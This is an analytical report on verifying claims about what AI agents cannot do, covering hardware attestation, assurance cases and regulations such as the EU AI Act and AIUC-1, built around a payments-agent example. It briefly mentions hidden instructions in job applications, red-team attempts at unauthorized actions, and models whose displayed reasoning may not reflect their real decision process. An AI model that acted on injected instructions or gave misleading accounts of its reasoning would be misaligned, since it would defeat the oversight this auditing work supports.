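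Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used real hardware to link an audit to the model that people later use. The auditor's tests and the model run inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that even its operator can't read or alter. The hardware signs a statement linking hashes of the model and the tests to the result. When someone later uses the model in such an environment, they receive a signed statement linking their prompt and the response to the same model and audit result. This would reveal if a company had accidentally deployed the wrong version.

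The prototype ran a small Llama 3.1 model at 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times the normal cost. They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The hardware can confirm that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so an audit of the compressed model is weaker evidence if a company uses the full version.

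A company that rents its model usually can't get this kind of evidence unless the provider offers it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) suggests rerunning the declared model on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. This works poorly when the model chooses its words partly at random. Sokolov explains that even with the same random choices, small differences in how computers do arithmetic can change the output.

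Attestation also shifts some trust to the chip's manufacturer and the verifier. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the measurement as a hash of the protected environment's initial code and configuration, so the measurement may not reflect what the agent later saves in memory or obtains from other systems. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* notes that an agent can acquire new tools without failing attestation.

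For the payments agent, attestation of the company's own machine would have given the same result in March and April, because the new function runs on the vendor's server. If the vendor's server had also supplied attestations, the company would have seen that the code had changed, but someone would still have had to find out that the new code could change bank accounts.

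## Assurance cases: joining the evidence into one argument

After the April change, the payments company redesigns its system around signed approval tokens, each naming a bank account that two procurement staff have approved. The payment service pays only those accounts, and the bank accepts instructions for account A only from the payment service. The company wants to repeat its claim for July to December 2027. It has permission exports, test results, a red-team report, logs and an inventory, but it has to explain why these items together support the claim.

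An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. If the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) focuses mainly on cases that have claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them. Such cases look like assurance, but nobody has examined whether the evidence supports the claim.

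### From nuclear plants to AI

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In other industries, assurance traditionally meant following detailed design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because the rules did not encourage companies to assess their own systems thoroughly.

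One of those accidents was the 1988 explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. Britain then required a safety case for every offshore installation. After November 1995, nobody could legally operate one until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, had accepted its case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes this as a shift of responsibility back to developers and operators, who had to argue that their systems were acceptably safe. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires safety cases for all the equipment it acquires, and aerospace and rail companies use them too.

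### The parts of a case

An assurance case starts with a top claim and breaks it into subclaims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. An argument explains why the subclaims or evidence justify the claim above them. The case also includes its context, such as the system version, and its assumptions, which are accepted without proof.

One subclaim in the payments case is that the payment service refuses every unapproved account. The evidence is a code review and a set of refused test payments. The argument is that, according to the review, every request passes through one function, and that this function refused every test account that lacked a token. The context is version 12 of the service, and one assumption is that nobody can forge procurement's signatures.

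Researchers in York and at the British firm Adelard developed two ways of drawing assurance cases as diagrams in the 1990s. The claims-arguments-evidence notation (CAE) has a symbol for each of its three parts. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls claims "goals", steps of reasoning "strategies" and evidence "solutions", and has further symbols for context and assumptions.

A diagram makes it easier to see when an argument is missing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found such a gap in the 2024 cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The template links a claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly to evidence, without an argument explaining how the evidence supports the claim.

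### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) divides defeaters, or reasons for doubt, into rebutting and undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a £1 test payment that reached an unapproved account. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, if the testers' copy of the payment service had stricter settings than the live one, payments refused in testing would be poor evidence about the live service.

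Bloomfield and Rushby made defeaters central to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their revision of the method. They want most arguments to be deductive, meaning that the subclaims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. A reviewer can then trace any doubt to a particular subclaim or piece of evidence. The writers of the case also search systematically for defeaters and record how they responded to each.

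*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how this search can include counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. The payments company could ask someone to write the strongest case that the agent *can* pay an unapproved account. Any step the writer could not complete would show what an attacker still needs.

The aim of an assurance case is an "indefeasible" argument, which Rushby (2017) defines in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* as one whose developers have considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment. Nobody can be certain of having reached that point, so the definition is more useful for guiding the search for what could go wrong than for deciding when to stop.

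*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a case about cyber misuse, which includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day. If someone finds a defeater for the supporting evidence, the writers can refute it, reduce its effect, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assurance 2.0* does not set a limit on residual doubt, so the people responsible for the system must choose one.

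Some defeaters remain unresolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters for one AI safety case, including the possibility that continued use of agents will change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. It classes this defeater as one that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve. The payments company has a similar problem if procurement staff gradually stop reading the requests they approve.

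AI models can suggest defeaters, which helps because industrial cases can be very large. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two such cases. The case for a car's cruise control has 317 nodes, and the case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider has 506. Human reviewers scored each part of each defeater as missing, generic, or specific and reasonable.

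### What changes for AI

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They assume a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The argument must be about outcomes, so a developer must show both that it followed its own safety policy and why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

In Buhl and colleagues' process, the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator uses the result. Reviewers should repeat some of the tests themselves. Buhl and colleagues favour this flexible approach because experts don't yet know which detailed rules would make advanced AI safe. They accept that it relies on reviewers' judgment and that inadequate cases may sometimes pass.

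Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for advanced AI start too late. Developers test a finished model and then argue that it is safe because they found no serious problems. Aerospace engineers also test their products, but their case for safety depends on decisions they made throughout the design. Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the case during development, though Feakins and colleagues consider their discussion of this too brief. The point also applies to the payments company, whose best evidence comes from redesigning access to account A rather than from testing the finished agent.

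In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published a classification of claims, arguments and evidence based on 112 studies. A claim may assert safety outright, assert it relative to another system, hold only under stated conditions, or depend on limits to what the system can do. The payments claim combines the last two types. The classification of arguments is more useful to an auditor, because each type of argument leaves a different question unanswered.

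| Type of argument | Version for the payments agent | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Each layer of control meets its own criteria. | Can a payment avoid all the layers? |
| Comparative | The agent misdirects no more payments than clerks did. | Can it misdirect any? |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below 1 percent. | Is the estimate sound? |
| Causal | The company found and removed the cause of the April problem. | Are there other causes? |
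| Capability-oriented | The agent can't get money out of account A without passing a check that it can't alter. | Does the analysis cover every route? |
| Normative | The company follows a recognised standard. | Does following the standard prevent forbidden payments? |

Only the capability-oriented argument directly addresses whether the agent can make a forbidden payment.

Lee and colleagues also sort evidence into seven families: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgment, formal proofs, operating records, and studies of a model's internal workings. They recommend judging all of it by criteria such as independence, coverage and recency, but found that many published cases don't state any. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after deployment.

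One of their own examples shows how easily a deductive argument can leave its most important premise unstated. An AI system for evaluating documents has four layers of protection, each of which meets its criteria. One criterion is a success rate above 95 percent on fairness and robustness tests. The conclusion is that the system is safe. This follows only if any system that meets the criteria for all four layers is safe, and the example gives no reason to believe this.

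### The payments case

The company's top claim is that from 1 July to 31 December 2027, under the conditions in its inventory, the agent cannot cause money from account A to reach an unapproved bank account. The attacker and the tolerated probability of 1 percent are the same as in the original claim.

Every payment either goes through the payment service or bypasses it. The service refuses a payment unless a valid token names the receiving account. To bypass the service, the agent needs either its own permission to instruct the bank or an indirect path, such as another system or a person. An indirect path could also produce a false token. If all these routes are closed on 1 July and nothing relevant changes before the end of the year, the top claim follows.

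| Subclaim | Main evidence | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no direct permission to move money. | Exported permission settings | The export omits an old key that can still instruct the bank. | The bank's own list of every credential that works on account A |
| The agent has no indirect path. | Analysis of effective permissions | The second approver signs whatever the first has signed, so deceiving one person is enough. | Each approver checks the account separately with the supplier, and both refuse a forged request in a test. |
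| No payment can bypass the enforcement point. | Code review and the bank's settings | The service skips the check when the token database is offline. | The auditor disconnects the database in a copy of the system, and payments stop. |
| The enforcement point withstands attack. | Adversarial tests with the agent's credentials | The testers weren't skilled enough to find a flaw. | The same team finds most of the flaws that the company planted in other copies. |
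| No forbidden payment occurred. | The bank's independent payment log | Someone altered the list of approved accounts used to check the log. | Copies of the tokens that an outside party stored on the day of approval |
| The configuration did not change. | Daily comparison with the inventory | A vendor changed a tool's code but not its definition. | Analysis showing that the tool can't issue tokens or instruct the bank, whatever its code does |

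The unchanged configuration needs particular attention. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes managed by people, and that systems run by AI challenge all three. The company can reduce the problem by designing the system so that most changes don't matter. The approval tokens do this for the vendor's new function.

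The subclaims about permission, indirect paths, the enforcement point and the configuration are the four premises of the deductive argument. The adversarial tests and the payment log check whether they are true. The argument needs all four to be true, so doubts about them can add up. If each premise has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4 percent. To guarantee that this chance is no more than 1 percent, the company would have to reduce the average doubt per premise to 0.25 percent.

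That calculation is cautious, because even if a premise is false, someone still has to exploit it to cause a forbidden payment. But nobody has a reliable way to measure a doubt as small as 0.25 percent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes calculating confidence as a research topic and says many assessments are likely to be qualitative. The auditor will probably have to judge whether each remaining defeater is serious and explain that judgment in the report.

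### Which evidence carries the most weight

The enforcement point is the most important part of the argument. The agent has permission to request payments, so if the service didn't check the receiving account, the claim would be false however good the other evidence was. The check also blocks routes that nobody has thought of, because all money leaving account A must pass through it. For instance, a clerk who believes a false email can no longer pay the invoice by hand.

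The original system had no such point. The company would have had to find every system and person able to move money, so its claim would have depended mainly on that list being complete. After the redesign, the auditor can concentrate on ways to obtain a false token, change the service or send the bank instructions in the service's name. Deceiving the procurement staff is probably the easiest of these, so the evidence about how they approve accounts deserves more scrutiny than the results of another thousand test invoices.

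The payment log adds little support for the word "cannot", but a single forbidden payment in it could overturn the whole case.

### When two pieces of evidence share a flaw

Suppose two teams look for indirect paths, one by analysing effective permissions and the other by attacking a copy of the system. If a path exists, each team has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 percent.

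But both teams may have started from the same diagram of the company's systems. If the diagram omits the old supplier portal, both will miss any path through it. Let c be the probability that the diagram omits the path, and m the probability that a team misses a path that is in the diagram. The probability that both teams miss the path is

c + (1 − c)m²

| Source of each team's 10 percent chance of missing the path | Both teams miss it | Odds that a path exists, after two clean reports |
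|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes only | 1 percent | One hundredth of the original odds |
| Diagram omits the path 5 percent of the time | 5.3 percent | About one nineteenth |
| Diagram omits the path 10 percent of the time | 10 percent | One tenth |

In the last row, the two reports together reduce the odds no more than one would alone. The last column assumes that neither team reports a path that doesn't exist.

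Evidence from different methods is not necessarily independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) attributes this point to earlier work on "multi-legged" arguments, which support one claim in several ways. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering whether a common cause could make all of it fail. The frontier AI case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* has this problem because two of its claims about what a model can't do rest on the same evaluation method.

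The payments case has several possible shared flaws. The two procurement approvers might rely on the same forged letter, which would make them effectively one check. The payment service and the auditor might both use a corrupted list of approved accounts, in which case the service would release a forbidden payment and the auditor would pass it. For each pair of items, the auditor should ask whether a single mistake could make both look sound. If so, a new source is more useful than further work with the old ones. For example, a second team could compile its own list of systems from the bank's and the network's records without seeing the diagram.

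### The Nimrod Review and Leveson's criticism

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the inquiry's conclusion: "It missed the key dangers. It was essentially a 'paperwork' exercise."

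Haddon-Cave (2017) later said in a speech that the work had been outsourced and had produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe. The faults included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and an assumption from the start that the aircraft was safe. The inquiry recommended the name "risk cases" to focus attention on danger, but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

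Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Someone whose goal is to prove safety will look for supporting evidence and interpret ambiguous results favourably, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Leveson sees this as a flaw in the method itself and opposes basing certification on an argument for safety. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

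The payments company has an incentive to write a favourable case, since its customers want to read that the agent cannot misdirect money. Its staff might spend weeks documenting refused payments and never ask what happens when the token database goes offline.

Leveson also cites the Nimrod inquiry as having placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, which goes further than Haddon-Cave did. The inquiry found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss, which is a reason to improve safety cases rather than abandon them. The inquiry still supports Leveson's warning, because nobody who approved the Nimrod's safety case noticed in time how bad it was.

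### How far the replies go

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and replies that this is why Britain and Australia rely on rigorous challenge by a regulator. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore system, so this isn't a neutral view, but the regulator's records do show real challenge. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995, HSE assessors had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept their cases, and 575 that might have prevented acceptance. The changes that followed included new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes.

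Leveson's critics also argue that other forms of certification have the same weakness. On a safety engineering mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why confirmation bias would not equally affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs. This is a fair objection to treating the bias as unique to safety cases, but it doesn't make the bias less serious.

Stating defeaters explicitly helps because writers must look for reasons they might be wrong. Writers can still choose defeaters they know how to answer, so someone else should propose some of them. At the payments company, the auditor could commission the counter-case and pay its author more for finding a working route.

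If the auditor had to prove that a route to a prohibited action exists, gaps in the evidence would help the developer. Buhl and colleagues place the burden of proof on the developer instead, but this works only if the reviewer is willing to reject an inadequate case. Independent challenge is therefore the most important of the three replies, because a compliant reviewer could accept weak answers to the defeaters and treat the burden as met.

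### Do assurance cases improve safety?

Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main review they found relied on published literature and interviews. Reports from large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and nobody can easily build the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without.

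Some of the most detailed evidence comes from British offshore regulation. The Health and Safety Executive examined the safety cases of 13 installations that gave enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell from 4 to 1.19 a year, a reduction of about 70 percent. Three older platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction.

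These figures are estimates from the companies' own safety cases rather than counts of actual deaths. They also include improvements the companies might have made anyway after Piper Alpha, and HSE thought the regulations alone were unlikely to explain the reduction. In a separate survey, nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others gave more credit to the public inquiry into the disaster.

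Of 1,102 offshore workers surveyed, 72 percent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks. This is weaker evidence for safety cases than it sounds, since a worthless one could also make workers more confident. Nearly a quarter of respondents wrongly believed safety cases were instructions from HSE to improve safety.

A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Leveson had claimed that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, but Wilkinson notes that Leveson gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim.

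The evidence suggests that writing a safety case can help people find hazards, but it doesn't show how many accidents this prevents or whether another method would work better. None of these studies tested whether an assurance case helps auditors judge what an AI agent cannot do. Habli and colleagues also note that safety cases use money that companies could spend on other safety work. By the end of 1995, the offshore industry had spent roughly £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the regulations, including paperwork and physical improvements. If the payments company can't afford both to restrict access to account A and to have the argument diagrammed, it should restrict access first.

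## What laws, standards and certification schemes ask for

The main laws, standards and certification schemes for AI agents call for controls, tests and records, but none requires a company to prove that a prohibited action is impossible. The payments company's claim therefore goes beyond what any rule is likely to require of it.

These instruments vary greatly in how binding they are. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, while several technical standards on logging, evaluation and authorization are still drafts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) gives auditors a checklist. AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents, and the White House accord is a set of voluntary promises by six AI companies.

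| Instrument | Evidence it asks for | Who produces it | Who checks it | Proof that an action is impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Logs, technical documentation, test reports, oversight measures | The system's provider; the company using it also keeps logs | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an outside body | No, controls and records |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 (drafts) | Mainly logs | The system's provider | Whoever assesses the system against the final standard | No, mainly records |
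| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | Evaluation results | Whoever runs the evaluation | Nobody in particular | No, measurements |
| IETF AIMS (draft) | Permissions and tamper-evident audit records | The authorization server and the agent's software | Each company decides | No, controls and records |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Policies, training, approvals, monitoring, vendor documents | The company using the agent | An internal or outside auditor | No, controls and records |
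| AIUC-1, alone or with SOC 2 | Settings, policies, logs, quarterly test reports | The certified company, and AIUC for the tests | Accredited auditors and AIUC | No, but testers attempt unauthorized actions |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside assessment of them | The AI developer | An auditor the developer hires, and a board committee | No, controls |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties for agents apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that only pays invoices probably falls under neither annex, but one that shortlists job applicants falls under Annex III. Its owner might well claim that it "cannot" reject anyone without a person's approval.

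The EU first planned to apply the Annex III duties from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. It does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, nor does it require an independent record or evidence that the log is complete. The recruiting agent could therefore comply and still leave an auditor with only its own log, which might omit some of the rejections.

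The provider of a high-risk system and the company that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for an audit. If the recruiting company makes a claim about January to June and the auditor arrives in September, the company may already have deleted the logs for January and February without breaking this rule.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), and intervene or stop the system. For most uses, it doesn't require anyone to approve each action before it takes effect, so a company could comply even if its agent can reject applicants without asking anyone.

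Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The documentation describes the system's design, oversight measures and testing, and includes dated and signed test reports. An auditor would find most of the evidence for an assurance case in it, but the provider doesn't have to argue that the tests justify a claim about what the agent cannot do.

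Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, which would include hiding instructions in a job application. One successful attack would disprove the company's claim that the agent cannot perform a prohibited action, but it would not necessarily show that the company had broken the law, because the required level is only "appropriate".

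For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an assessment by an outside body, and authorities can ask any provider for its documentation and logs. A customer of the recruiting company should therefore not assume that an independent auditor has examined the agent just because it complies with the Act.

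Two draft standards could add detail on logging: ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on logs for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The European draft could matter more in law, because once the EU officially lists a finished European standard, a company that follows it is presumed under the Act to meet the duties the standard covers. Zhao and colleagues looked at drafts on logging, documentation, evaluation and authorization, and report that none of those they could read specifies which records would settle a particular claim.

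### Drafts on authorization and evaluation

The most useful draft for a claim about approvals is AIMS, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. AIMS builds on OAuth, a common system for giving software limited access to a service. It states that confirmations in an agent's chat window "do not by themselves constitute authorization" without a grant from the authorization server.

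AIMS also distinguishes grants that a signed-in person approves from grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf. A log entry marked "authorized" may therefore refer to an action that no person approved, so the auditor has to check which type of grant was used.

AIMS is stricter than Article 12 about integrity because it requires audit records to be tamper-evident. But its seven minimum fields record the requested action without details such as the recipient, so a payments log could contain all seven and still not show where any money went. Zhao and colleagues note that in its list of agent risks, OWASP, a software security nonprofit, does ask companies to log such details.

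AIMS also leaves each company to write its own policy and compliance criteria. If the payments company's policy let the agent pay anyone, the agent could send money to an unapproved account and still have a valid grant for it. The draft's requirements apply only to software that implements it and create no legal duty.

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. It is a programme of work, so an auditor can't test a company against it. NIST has also published a draft on documentation, which doesn't cover whole AI systems, and a draft on evaluation, AI 200-2.

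AI 200-2 warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". The payments company's 300 test invoices are such a proxy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anyone relying on a benchmark should name the exact system and version tested, compare the results with a trivial baseline, and enable others to repeat the test. A result that meets all three conditions still may not hold in a new deployment.

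### What an auditor's checklist covers

The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its guidelines for audits of companies that use AI services, which describes the payments company well. One control is to "establish security boundaries for agents". To assess it, the auditor checks five things:

- whether the acceptable use policy covers agents, and staff have received it
- whether employees get training before they use agents
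- whether the company approves agent tools on the basis of documented risk assessments
- whether it monitors agents for violations and unexpected behaviour
- whether it requires vendors to document what their agents can do and how they control them

None of these checks involves reading the agent's permissions or attempting a prohibited action. The payments company could have passed all five while its agent was still able to change a supplier's bank account.

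Under other, more demanding parts of the guidelines, auditors should determine whether access rules give users and systems only the permissions they need, and confirm that the company runs regular red-team exercises. Some of those exercises should cover "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than is safe. An auditor who wants evidence about what the agent cannot do should therefore use these parts to test the limits on its actions.

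### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 comes closer than the other instruments to testing a claim like the payments company's. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the certification in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

AIUC submitted *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The document reproduces the requirements as they stood on 15 July 2026. Three of them deal directly with prohibited actions. For each, AIUC lists the main controls as "shoulds" and the supplementary ones as "mays".

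| Requirement | What the company should do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| B006: prevent unauthorized agent actions | Restrict the agent to approved services; monitor for attempts to go beyond them | Run the agent's code in a sandbox; watch for changes to tool definitions; check each tool call against a policy before it runs |
| D003: restrict unsafe tool calls | Allow only approved functions and check their inputs; set rate limits and transaction caps; log every call | Require human approval for sensitive operations; review how the agent uses its tools |
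| D004: third-party testing of tool calls | Have qualified outsiders test for unauthorized actions at least every three months; record the scope, results and fixes | |

The "may" column includes several controls that would have helped the payments company. Watching for changes to tool definitions, for example, might have revealed the vendor's new function in April. Human approval is also optional, so a certificate doesn't show that a person approves the agent's payments.

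AIUC gives an example of the evidence for an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The company supplies the settings that restrict and check tool calls, the transaction limits, the records of calls the agent made and, if it has chosen to require human approval, evidence of that. An outside tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data and make decisions beyond its role. The final report includes the criteria for passing, the findings, the fixes, the results of retesting and the remaining risk.

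This is a good mix of evidence because it combines settings and logs with deliberate attempts at violations. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of part of the standard, lists the outside testing as mandatory and a report on it as the accepted evidence. But D004 sets no minimum number of attempts and no maximum success rate for attacks, so two companies could both meet it after tests of very different difficulty.

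The payments company's original system might have satisfied the main controls. The agent used only approved tools, the payment service checked that each supplier was on the list, payments above £10,000 needed approval, and the company could have logged every call. But the agent could still redirect money by editing a supplier's record and then paying that supplier, since its role authorized both steps. Certification would have depended on whether a tester thought to combine them.

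Large numbers of tests don't remove this problem. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* reports that the voice AI company's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. If an agent passed all of 417 independent tests in a category, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.7 percent. That bound may be useful for a customer service agent, but the payments claim would require one about 1,400 times lower.

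### How long a certificate lasts and what it covers

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for twelve months, as long as technical testing takes place at least every three months, according to *What is AIUC-1* by CompliancePoint, a consultancy that sells AI compliance services. CompliancePoint adds that companies with AI governance already in place may get certified in five to ten weeks. A company seeking certification fills in a questionnaire with its auditor to decide which controls apply, and an internal agent with little access to data needs fewer controls.

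Quarterly testing is much better than annual testing, but a lot can change in three months. If a tester had examined the payments agent at the end of March, the vendor's new function could have gone untested until the end of June. A certificate could have stayed valid during that time, even though the payments claim would have expired as soon as the function appeared.

AIUC-1 asks companies to decide which changes need formal approval. Its examples include a new model, a material change to the model's main instructions, added or removed guardrails, and a 10 percent change in test performance. The examples don't include a new function in a vendor's tool. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter. It says the changes that should lead to reassessment include changes to tools, connected systems, credentials, permissions and memory. The payments company would do better to follow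 that list.

AIUC says that a certificate ordinarily shows conformity with specified criteria and does not guarantee safety. It advises financial institutions that a provider's certificate cannot by itself show that a particular use of AI is properly configured and controlled. If the payments company bought a certified agent, it would still have to show its own customers what that agent could do with access to account A.

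AIUC warns that the reasoning a model displays may not reflect how it reached a decision. It recommends that auditors treat such reasoning as an unverified explanation and rely instead on records of tool calls, permissions, approvals and results. This advice is consistent with the evidence about models' accounts of their own behaviour.

### The pairing with SOC 2

In 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes it as joining established assurance practice with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

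SOC 2 covers a company's general controls, and AIUC-1 covers what its agent does. An auditor of the payments company would want evidence of both, because the agent's test results mean little if any engineer can change the payment service without approval.

Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 doesn't prove that a prohibited action is impossible. A SOC 2 opinion covers the controls in the company's description of its system, and the AIUC-1 tests cover the agent the company submits. A customer should check that both include the component that blocks forbidden payments. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and, according to the Journal of Accountancy, is taking comments until mid-January.

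### Questions about who runs AIUC-1

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises three questions about AIUC-1, the first about its scope. The standard contains no definition of an AI agent. Vendors can therefore choose which of their products to submit as agents, and with what tools, data and setting. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. Without that check, a vendor could certify an agent with few permissions and sell one with many.

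The vendor chooses the auditor, and auditing firms compete for repeat business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC itself accredits the auditors, whereas accredited certification bodies handle certification for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

Zeltser considers AIUC's own incentives the most serious issue. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The outside auditors review documents and controls. BSI, for example, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The company that tests whether the agent can take unauthorized actions is therefore independent of the vendor but gains from issuing certificates.

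Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would bear the losses if certified agents failed. This is reasonable up to a point, since most auditors would not have to pay for a lenient test. But an insurer can profit from an agent that sometimes fails, as long as the premiums cover the claims. It needs to estimate the risk correctly, while a customer who has read "cannot" expects the risk to be close to zero. The incentive also applies only to agents that AIUC insures and losses that the policy covers.

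AIUC has disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance. It has also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence", and that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment.

The accounting firm KPMG has had one of its agents certified under AIUC-1 and is joining a consortium of security leaders that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder said this could lead to "a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG later audits other companies against AIUC-1, those companies' customers should know about both connections.

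### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. The text, published by the American Presidency Project, has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, but federal legislation may follow, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

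The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** Each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an outside auditor, and announces a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** Each company has minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

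There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company can meet the December date by signing a contract.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired in December could help with planning or carry out agreed tests, but couldn't properly agree to give an opinion on whether a company meets standards that don't exist yet. The standards will be the companies' own, so the auditor will need to judge whether they are specific and complete enough to test.

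Even a thorough audit under the accord would provide little evidence about the payments agent. It might show that the model's developer monitors its systems well, which would matter if the payments company relied on the model to decline forbidden payments. It would not cover the payment service, the supplier database or the clerk.

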